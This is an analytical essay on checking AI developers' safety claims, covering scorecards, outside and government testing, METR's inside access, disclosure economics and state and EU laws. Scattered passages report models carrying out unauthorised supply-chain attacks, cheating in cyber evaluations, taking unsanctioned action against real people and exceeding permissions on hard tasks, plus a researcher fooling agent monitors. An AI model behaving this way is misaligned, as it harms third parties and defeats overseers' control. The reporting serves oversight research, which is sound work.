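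Seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting, which the companies had promised. Only five companies had published the results of adversarial testing on their main model. Google described three kinds of outside testing for Gemini but did not report the results. These gaps are more serious than the low scores for security, because the companies had never promised to describe their security. However, a zero for reporting is not always a breach, because the commitments cover only models above a certain level of ability. The researchers gave Palantir zeros for reporting although they did not think it made such models.

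A score of one may rest only on the company's word. Both of Microsoft's points for protecting model weights come from the paper it wrote for the UK government in 2023, and Wang and colleagues had no way to check the paper's claims about security. The paper left out the test of Sydney in India, though that omission does not make its security claims false.

The researchers also gave companies credit for good steps even when their other conduct conflicted with those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Scores also go out of date. At the end of 2024, Google earned six of the seven points for public reporting, but less than three months later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

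Wang and colleagues argue that scoring disclosure is justified because the companies made these commitments in public and have said they support transparency. They add that companies could probably reveal more without harming their security or business. For example, at least one company met each indicator on protecting model weights, so others could presumably publish as much.

This is a good argument for asking companies to publish more, but the 17% average measures only how much they say about protecting their model weights.

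### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute relies much more on expert judgement. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. It used news reports and outside benchmark results as well as company documents. It also sent out a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered.

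Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. Each expert gave a company one letter grade per domain and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them. The table shows the overall results and the grades in two of the domains.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
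|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

Small differences in letter grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02. If one reviewer had graded it a full letter higher in one domain, it could have kept its C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, whose general counsel had publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own policy in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. That connection doesn't make her grades wrong, but it gives readers a reason to want to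 see them.

The index grades companies on both conduct and disclosure. The domain on current harms includes outside safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use. The domain on information sharing includes whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. Endorsing that call is a political position, and a company could decline to endorse it while testing its models very carefully. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh the first time it did not return the survey. However, it also failed the domain on current harms in that edition, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of minors.

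The institute does not score how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. Wang and colleagues faced the same lack of information and recorded zeros. Leaving the subject out is fairer to a company that has good security but keeps it private, but it removes any pressure to disclose more. The institute says it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

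#### Weakened promises to pause

The most noticed finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. One reviewer blamed Anthropic in particular, writing that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

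The evidence is clearest for Anthropic, which removed its commitment in version 3.0 of its policy. It is weaker for OpenAI, because the version of the framework with the exception for rivals, which the reviewer criticised, also contains the promise to halt development of a Critical model. According to the institute, Google DeepMind "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta also backslid. Readers can check both claims against the old and new policies.

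None of this shows that a company continued past a point where it had promised to pause. The index also came out before OpenAI paused its largest training run in August 2026. That pause might have improved reviewers' opinion of OpenAI's conduct, but it would not have changed the text of its framework.

### Scoring the policies themselves

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until February 2025 to publish their safety policies. The Midas Project (2025) graded them that month in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and found that ten of the 16, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

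The tracker combines fact and opinion. Anyone can check whether a company kept its promise to publish a policy by the deadline. The Midas Project also found all the companies' risk thresholds too vague, but whether a reader agrees depends on how much precision they expect.

The grades from February 2025 are also out of date. xAI, for example, published a fuller framework that August. By December 2025, METR listed policies from ten of the original 16 signatories. The other six were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, which is stronger evidence of a broken promise than any of the letter grades.

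The Midas Project gave Anthropic a B- in 2025. In 2026, after Anthropic had dropped the promise to pause, the institute also gave the company's framework a B-. Different people graded the policy by different standards, so the matching grades do not mean that it was as strong as before.

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, also rates companies' safety frameworks. It looks at how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets thresholds, what it does to reduce them, and who is responsible. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute used SaferAI's four categories in its own index, along with evidence that SaferAI supplied, but its own reviewers did the grading. If the two organisations agree about a company's framework, that is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent studies.

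### Why the rankings differ

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure rather than safety. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering training data, computing power, the model itself and how people use it. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney both scored 14.

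| Company | Wang and colleagues, White House commitments | Future of Life Institute, safety practices | Wan and colleagues, transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83%, first of 16 | C, second of nine | Fifth of the six companies scored in every edition |
| Anthropic | 80%, second | C+, first | Ahead of OpenAI |
| Meta | 67%, joint fifth | D+, fourth | Last of the six |
| IBM | 53%, seventh | Not graded | 95, first of 13 |
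| xAI | Not a signatory | F, seventh | 14, joint last |

OpenAI's results differ the most between the two scorecards. It came first on the White House commitments but near the bottom of the large developers on transparency. The evidence for the two scorecards is about a year apart, but Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both. The main reason for the gap is probably that the scorecards measure different things. OpenAI publishes a lot about red-teaming and dangerous capabilities, which earned it points under the White House commitments. Like most of the large developers, it says little about its training data and computing power, which make up much of the transparency index.

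IBM scored zero for red-teaming, security of model weights and rewards for people who report flaws under the White House commitments. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies tend to be more open about how they build their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies of this kind earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing data, computing and other inputs.

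Effort also affects scores. Companies that wrote their own reports for the transparency index scored considerably higher on average than those whose reports the researchers compiled. But OpenAI trailed Anthropic even though OpenAI wrote its own report and Anthropic did not. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic had disclosed enough on almost every indicator where OpenAI had, and on some others.

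Comparisons over time need similar care. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 and that Meta dropped from 60 to 31. But the researchers had rewritten the indicators and added companies that had never taken part, so the fall in the average does not measure how much less the same companies disclosed. A better test is whether a company has stopped publishing something it used to publish. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was among the three highest scorers.

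## Comparing public statements with outside tests and inside access

Researchers who score company documents usually cannot tell whether the documents are true. Outsiders can sometimes find out by testing a model or getting a company to show them its internal systems. Nobody appears to have counted how often such checks confirm what developers say, and the published cases are too few and too varied to give a rate. In the best-documented cases, outsiders mostly confirmed the claims they tested but also found things the developer had not mentioned.

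### Repeated testing from outside

Anyone who can pay to use a public model can test it without the developer's permission, and repeating a test can show when the model's behaviour changes. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system that tracks which subjects chatbots refuse to write about. They chose 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 from research on Chinese internet censorship. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics and used the same version of each page throughout, so that later edits could not affect the results.

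In the summer of 2025, the system sent each Wikipedia page to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek about every two weeks and told them to repeat the text. It added GPT-5 after its release in August. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained an error code or a phrase such as "I can't repeat". Wikipedia pages are fairly neutral in tone, so a refusal is more likely to be about the subject than the style.

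The results support OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 openly refuses fewer requests. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. However, about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the text's length, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models refused a little over 1%. Excluding them is debatable, because GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of longer pages and Dai and colleagues doubt that length was the real reason. The count also omits answers in which a model quietly summarised or cut the text, and GPT-5 was the model most likely to offer a version with parts removed. The results therefore don't show that GPT-5 was much more willing to reproduce sensitive material.

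The researchers also found changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from zero to 20%. Each topic had only about ten pages, so a few refusals could change these rates a lot. The 20% for abortion was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

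Models can also answer the same request differently from one run to the next. When GPT-4.1 also began refusing more abortion pages, the researchers sent it several pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page included for comparison. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the routine test had recorded no refusal for it. The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased. This is plausible, but they had no similar repeated runs from before September, and the result for "Anti-abortion movements" shows that a single run can miss a refusal.

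The researchers also could not establish why the refusals changed. Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication that same week, but the researchers say they can only speculate about a connection. From outside, a deliberate policy change can look the same as a side effect of a technical update.

None of this breaches a frontier safety policy, since those policies cover dangerous capabilities, not encyclopedia articles. The method would be more useful for checking safety claims if researchers applied it to dangerous requests. For example, they could send a model the same questions about chemical weapons every week and see whether refusals fell after an update. Cost is a serious obstacle. Dai and colleagues estimate that running their tests weekly for a year would cost about $11,000 to $14,000, and that repeating each request enough to measure random variation could raise this a hundredfold.

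Researchers can also gather evidence without the developer's help from conversations that users post online. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 183,420 of them from X and found that monthly incidents of scheming or related behaviour rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026. Posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But people tend to post the conversations that surprised them, so researchers cannot use these figures to check a company's claim about how often its model misbehaves.

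### The UK institute's tests of Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can test models before release and with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. It needs the developer's cooperation for this.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026 and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. On 1 December, AISI published the results of its own test, a simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI considered the results to support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The results also fit OpenAI's lower rating of Sol, which was High.

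AISI's results are good corroboration of OpenAI's ratings. AISI built the test with a security company, not with OpenAI, and the security company's chief executive wrote that he had expected the test to remain unsolved for much longer. The evidence is slightly stronger for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI published that model's rating three months before AISI published its results. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, so OpenAI may have known the outcome when it announced that model's rating. The test covers only part of OpenAI's definition of Critical, since it used a single simulated network.

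AISI confirmed that the models are dangerous, but OpenAI's claim that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release needs checking more. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) notes that the institute disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. The test therefore provides no evidence that AISI approved the release, though readers could easily assume it did because the institute supports OpenAI's rating.

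Outside tests are also better at disproving a claim that a model is safe than at confirming one. If OpenAI had rated Astra below Critical, a single success on a suitable test could have cast serious doubt on the rating. A failure would have been weaker evidence in its favor, because testers with more time or better tools might have succeeded.

Another AISI result fits less well with what OpenAI said at launch. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company called Astra "our most aligned model". As evidence, it described a test based on the break-in at Hugging Face, which measures whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. On 28 September, however, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier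 OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target relies on.)

Both results may be correct, because the tests were different and a model can behave better in some situations than in others. The discrepancy therefore doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, but AISI's finding is evidence against it, and "most aligned" is a much broader claim than a single test can support. OpenAI did not ignore outside testers, since it included sections on alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research in Astra's system card. An investigator should compare those sections with the launch post and with AISI's later findings.

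AISI has disclosed problems in its own testing. In 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It also reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations. These disclosures make AISI a more credible source, but the cheating is also a reason to ask how AISI ruled it out in any later test.

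The date of a government test can matter as much as its result, as it did when Google gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. The lack of a post on AISI's blog is only weak evidence that no test happened. The blog has posts on pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but none about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google says the institute tested.

### What METR saw inside four companies

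For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to internal models and private usage information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR also heard privately about incidents and received information about the models' design and the companies' monitoring. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's agents.

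Some of this evidence still rested on what the companies said in private. For example, METR relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' written reasoning to look legible. The models and the monitoring software are better evidence because METR could test them itself.

METR was studying whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies, not whether the companies had kept their promises. But reviewers with similar access could answer several questions that outsiders cannot. Anthropic's records should show when it determined that an internal model was risky enough to start the 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis. A reviewer with access to OpenAI's systems could find out which internal deployments the company's monitoring did not cover.

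METR first wrote a private report for each company, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement. Although the companies had a say in how non-public evidence was used, METR published its finding that the researcher inside Anthropic had disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. It added that monitoring the researcher's notes as well would have exposed the attempt almost immediately.

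Under METR's confidentiality rules, only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer made it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). Staff may use only public information when commenting on AI companies. METR also warns them against confirming that they don't have access to something, because that reveals information by exclusion. An investigator therefore learns nothing when METR's staff decline to say whether they have seen a model. If Anthropic gave METR access to Mythos before the leak on 26 March, METR's researchers would have known about the model but could not have said so.

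METR doesn't accept funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from these companies. It also depends on them for access, so a company that disliked its findings could make later work harder.

These terms are still much better than METR's earliest ones. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to publish its findings. It asked people not to describe that work as an audit. When a company announces that outsiders tested its model, readers have reason to ask whether the testers were free to publish what they found.

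METR (2026) also used unpublished material from Anthropic to review a public claim. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR released two versions of its review in May, one of the report as it first received it and one covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. It promised a further review if the published changes affected its opinions. Releasing both versions is good practice, because readers of a review of only the corrected text would not see what the company had originally claimed.

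### Open sources in proposals for verification

Governments may eventually want to check each other's compliance with rules on AI, which is harder than checking a company that cooperates. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for methods that would work even against a country determined to hide a violation. They propose six:

- security features built into AI chips
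- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each of the six methods could in principle verify compliance by itself, though those based on chips and sensors still need a lot of research. Open-source information is not one of the six, but Baker and colleagues mention it, along with satellite images, among the "less robust" supplements.

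That seems right, since a party with something to hide controls much of what it publishes. But open sources can help inspectors decide where to look. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking a party's declared uses of computing from finding undeclared ones. A public remark is poor evidence about whether a declared model passed its tests, but it may be the first sign of an undeclared model. For example, Parakhin's posts about Sydney could not show whether Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board had approved the test in India, but an inspector who had read them would have known to ask for the board's records on the test.

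A company that has made only voluntary promises can turn such an inspector away. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear weapons agreements do. A refusal would then be much stronger evidence than a company's "no comment" is today.

The table applies the same reasoning to the four questions about a developer's promises.

| Question | Public statements | Repeated outside tests | Government tests | Inside access |
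|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the model deployed? | Often good evidence, especially if a speaker gives dates or names users | Can reveal a change in a public model, but cannot reach a private one | Show only that the institute had access | Good evidence, including on internal use, if the company hides nothing |
| Was it tested? | Mostly the company's own account | No evidence about the company's tests | Good evidence about the institute's own tests and their dates | Good evidence if reviewers can see test records |
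| Were the safeguards in place? | Weak evidence, apart from admissions of failure | Good evidence on refusals, none on internal monitoring | Good evidence only if the institute tests the safeguards themselves | The best evidence, but only for the systems that reviewers see |
| Was the public told? | Dated documents usually settle it | Can reveal changes that nobody announced | Can reveal results or dates that the company left out | Can reveal what the company withheld, but reviewers may be unable to publish it |

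## How companies can shape the evidence, and what a false statement costs

People without inside access depend mostly on what developers choose to publish. A company can mislead them by choosing what to publish, without saying anything false, and this is often legal. Lying is riskier, though the penalties vary greatly from one law to another.

### Methods of shaping the record

The simplest way for a company to shape the evidence is to publish less. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, so critics had no test results to examine and could argue only about whether it should have published one.

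Delaying a report works because people pay most attention to a model when it comes out. A report published a month later changes few minds, and although critics can still call it late, they can no longer say it is missing. A single delay may have an innocent cause, so a pattern over several releases is better evidence of deliberate delay.

Vague wording lets a company decide afterwards what it promised. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can prove that its safeguards failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A company can get a similar effect by redefining a term to change which models its policy covers. This is harder to spot because the policy's text stays the same, so comparing versions would not reveal the change. xAI appeared to do this when it said that its limit on dishonesty did not apply to a coding model.

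A company can also limit who may speak, as OpenAI once did through its exit agreements. The people who know most then stay quiet, and outsiders hear mainly from executives and press officers.

Publishing only favourable details is harder to detect. Suppose Ostrel, the hypothetical developer, runs 12 safety tests, does well on five and describes only those five in its launch post. Every sentence in the post is true, but readers will think the model passed every test. They could discover the omission if Ostrel had published a list of planned tests beforehand. Large companies normally hire people to present their work well, and OpenAI is not the only AI developer that does this for safety. Marketing Brew found that Cohere wanted a manager to prepare "thoughtful messaging strategies" for sensitive policy questions, and that Anthropic wanted someone to tell businesses about the "transformative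 potential of safe AI".

Companies may exaggerate their models' dangers as well as conceal them. A developer that describes its model as almost too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is very capable. For example, Sam Altman's post about the hacking ability of GPT-5.3-Codex was more dramatic than the model's system card.

Bollinger and colleagues report that the specialists in their 14 interviews were particularly consistent in advising that AI companies be treated as interested parties, not neutral sources. One practitioner said that dramatic stories, including those about systems "going rogue", may have as much to do with investor relations as with what happened. The example was Moltbook, a social network advertised as being for AI agents only. Later analysis suggested that people ran or directed a significant proportion of the accounts. Bollinger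 and colleagues extend the advice to safety reports and transparency schemes, which a company may use partly to look better than its competitors, even if everything in them is accurate.

The study is limited as evidence because the interviewees are anonymous, the researchers don't report how many of them gave this advice, and the subject was detecting AI systems outside human control, not broken promises. The advice is still sound, because companies clearly have these incentives. But a company with something to gain may be telling the truth. An investigator who dismissed OpenAI's account of the break-in at Hugging Face as advertising would have been wrong, and could have learned so by asking Hugging Face.

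The table gives rough ratings of how cheaply a company could fake each kind of statement and how likely outsiders would be to notice.

| Kind of statement | Cost of faking it | Chance that outsiders catch a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Low if the promise is vague, higher if it is specific | High for promises with dates or numbers, otherwise low |
| System card | Fairly high, because many staff would know and the law may punish it | Moderate for claims about a public model, low for claims about internal safeguards |
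| Launch post | Low | High for release dates and benchmark scores, low for "our safest model" |
| Documentation for software developers | High, because customers' products would stop working | High |
| Job advertisement | Low | Low |
| Prepared talk or interview | Low | Moderate if the speaker names customers or dates, otherwise low |
| Reply on social media | Very low | Low, unless somebody else knows the facts |
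| Answer to a questionnaire | Low | Low, unless the answer conflicts with a published document |
| Report by outside testers | High, because the company would have to deceive or silence the testers | Moderate |

A specific claim in a casual reply, such as Mikhail Parakhin's about India and Indonesia, can be easier to check than a vague one in a system card.

### Why silence should look bad

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, separately explained why a seller may be unable to hide unfavorable information. In both papers, the seller knows how good the product is and can prove it at no cost. The seller can stay silent but cannot lie successfully. Buyers know all this, so they assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out.

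Suppose five companies have tested their safeguards and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. The public knows the five scores but not which company got which. Each company wants the public's estimate of its score to be as high as possible.

| Companies still silent | Public's estimate for a silent company | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 50 | Those with 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30 and 10 | 30 | The one with 50 |
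| 30 and 10 | 20 | The one with 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Each time the better companies publish their scores, people lower their estimate of the rest, which gives another company a reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling. It ends when only the worst company is silent, and everyone can infer its score from that silence.

The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If a company could prove its exact score but says only that it got at least 30, buyers should assume it got 30. Readers of safety claims can likewise assume that a company did the least that would make its statement true.

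The AI industry doesn't fit these assumptions well. Publishing a detailed report may help competitors, attackers and lawyers. Suppose this harms each company as much as losing 25 points. The companies with 90 and 70 points still publish. The one with 50 would end up with 25 if it published, so it prefers to stay silent and have the public assume 30. The public then underrates this company and overrates the one with 10.

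The public also may not know whether a company has any results to publish. Suppose five more companies never ran the test and would have averaged 50. The companies that scored 90, 70 and 50 publish. The seven silent companies average about 41, so the public may estimate that the one that scored 10 scored about 41. This is a good reason to require companies to report whether they ran a test. Otherwise, a company that expects a bad result may do better by not testing.

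Unravelling also assumes that outsiders can verify a company's claims and that customers will punish it for leaving things out. Both assumptions are doubtful, because outsiders usually cannot verify claims about internal safeguards and many customers never read system cards. Unravelling is most likely when a company says it has tested a public model, its competitors publish their test results, and large customers ask for such results. It is least likely for the security of model weights, about which most companies say very little.

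### When talk is cheap

Most talks, interviews and launch posts contain claims that nobody can verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when a speaker faces no penalty for lying, how much a listener can learn from such claims depends on how far apart the two sides' interests are.

Imagine that a company knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and wants the public to think the model is 10 points safer than it is. If the company announced exact numbers, the public would learn to subtract 10 and the company would respond by adding more. Exact numbers would soon mean nothing, but broad categories can survive. With a bias of 10 points, the company can credibly use at most two:

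- "Acceptable" for models from 0 to 30, which the public takes to mean 15 on average
- "Excellent" for models from 30 to 100, which the public takes to mean 65 on average

A company whose model is at 30 would like the public to believe it is at 40. The public takes "acceptable" to mean 15 and "excellent" to mean 65. Both are 25 points away from 40, so the company has no reason to prefer either word. Companies above 30 do better with "excellent" and those below do better with "acceptable", so nobody gains by lying, but "excellent" now covers 70% of the scale.

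With a bias of 1 point, the company could use seven categories. With a bias of 25 points or more, its statements carry no information. They also carry none if the company wants to look as safe as possible regardless of the facts, which may be the aim of many launch posts.

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a speaker may be more believable in public than in private if the listeners would reward opposite lies. A developer that exaggerates its model's hacking ability may please investors but invite regulation, while one that plays it down may avoid regulation but disappoint investors. For that reason, OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached Critical is probably more credible than a private remark to an investor would have been.

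Crawford and Sobel's model leaves out the reputational damage and legal penalties that can follow a lie. Grossman's paper covers a related remedy, the warranty, in which a seller who cannot prove quality beforehand promises to pay if the product fails. A seller of bad products cannot afford to make that promise. An AI developer could similarly agree to compensate anyone its models attack during testing, which would be better evidence of its confidence in its safeguards than another post about them.

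### Companies that publish more give critics more to find

A count of known failures partly measures openness, so it can make the more open company look worse. Suppose that Ostrel and a rival each have 20 faults in their safety work. Ostrel publishes enough for critics to find half of its faults, while the rival publishes enough for critics to find a tenth. Critics will find ten faults at Ostrel and two at the rival. Even if the rival had 60 faults, they would find only six.

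In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the best evidence against OpenAI came from its own system card. If OpenAI had left out the passage on internal monitoring, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case.

One reply is to compare companies only on subjects they have all reported on. If Ostrel's rival publishes only on cybersecurity, critics can compare the two on cybersecurity and count the rival's silence on other subjects against it. Scorecards such as Wang and colleagues' already penalize silence by giving zeros for missing evidence. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the rival may have chosen cybersecurity as its strongest subject, and two reports on the same subject can differ greatly in detail.

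OpenAI made a version of this complaint when California sued it in November 2026. A spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). He has a point if other companies have had similar incidents and said less about them. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack on Hugging Face secret, since the victim knew about it. A few days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Their complaint also depends partly on incidents that had become public, so the selection effect applies to it too.

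Close monitoring may also lead staff to say less. An engineer whose passing remark becomes a news story will probably be more careful next time, and the company may require approval for every talk. This would have little effect on the evidence from safety policies, which lawyers already check, but it could end the casual remarks that reveal undisclosed deployments. Nobody appears to have measured the effect. Investigators could compare how often a company's staff mention unreleased models before and after a controversy, though a drop might have other causes.

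Critics can reduce the harm by criticizing the company instead of the engineer and by giving credit for voluntary disclosure. They should also distinguish a company that reported its own failure from one that outsiders caught. Otherwise companies will learn that they get the same criticism either way and stop reporting their failures.

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Nolan explains that these are risks of incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

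The law also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A delay like the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably be illegal. Google released its upgraded Deep Think in February 2026, a week before the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the card may have been late under this rule. No authority appears to have addressed this.

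Legislators defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could not easily avoid the rule by calling a public release "experimental", but it might argue that a trial with selected customers was an evaluation. The definition does not cover use by the company's own staff.

SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI has argued in its defence that its rule on internal safeguards was ambiguous. If it honestly and reasonably believed that it had complied, the exemption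 may protect its statements about compliance. The exemption doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. Gallagher points out that OpenAI was valued at $730 billion, and $1 million is about 0.00014% of that. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened the bill and dropped liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically asks companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it.

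Large developers must also report serious incidents to the state. They normally have 15 days to do so, but only 24 hours if people could soon be killed or badly hurt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to also require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. A year earlier, it had lobbied against the law, warning that small companies could not absorb the costs. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary.

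### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can sue over false statements. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

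The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The Code requires more detailed reporting than SB 53. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, has a developer complete a full model report before putting a model on the market. The developer also repeats its full risk assessment for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets summaries only "as necessary". Outsiders may therefore learn less from the Code than its length suggests, though the regulator can compare a company's public claims with its full report.

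| Law | Who can seek penalties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general and certain other public lawyers | $2,500 per violation |
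| Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | Florida's attorney general and state prosecutors | $10,000 per violation |

The European penalty is the largest for a single violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined $600 million for, among other things, supplying misleading information to the European Commission. The Commission has been able to impose such fines on developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

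The two state consumer laws set smaller penalties per violation, but a court may count a great many violations. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was that high because the company had sent out so many misleading communications.

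### Cases over false claims about AI

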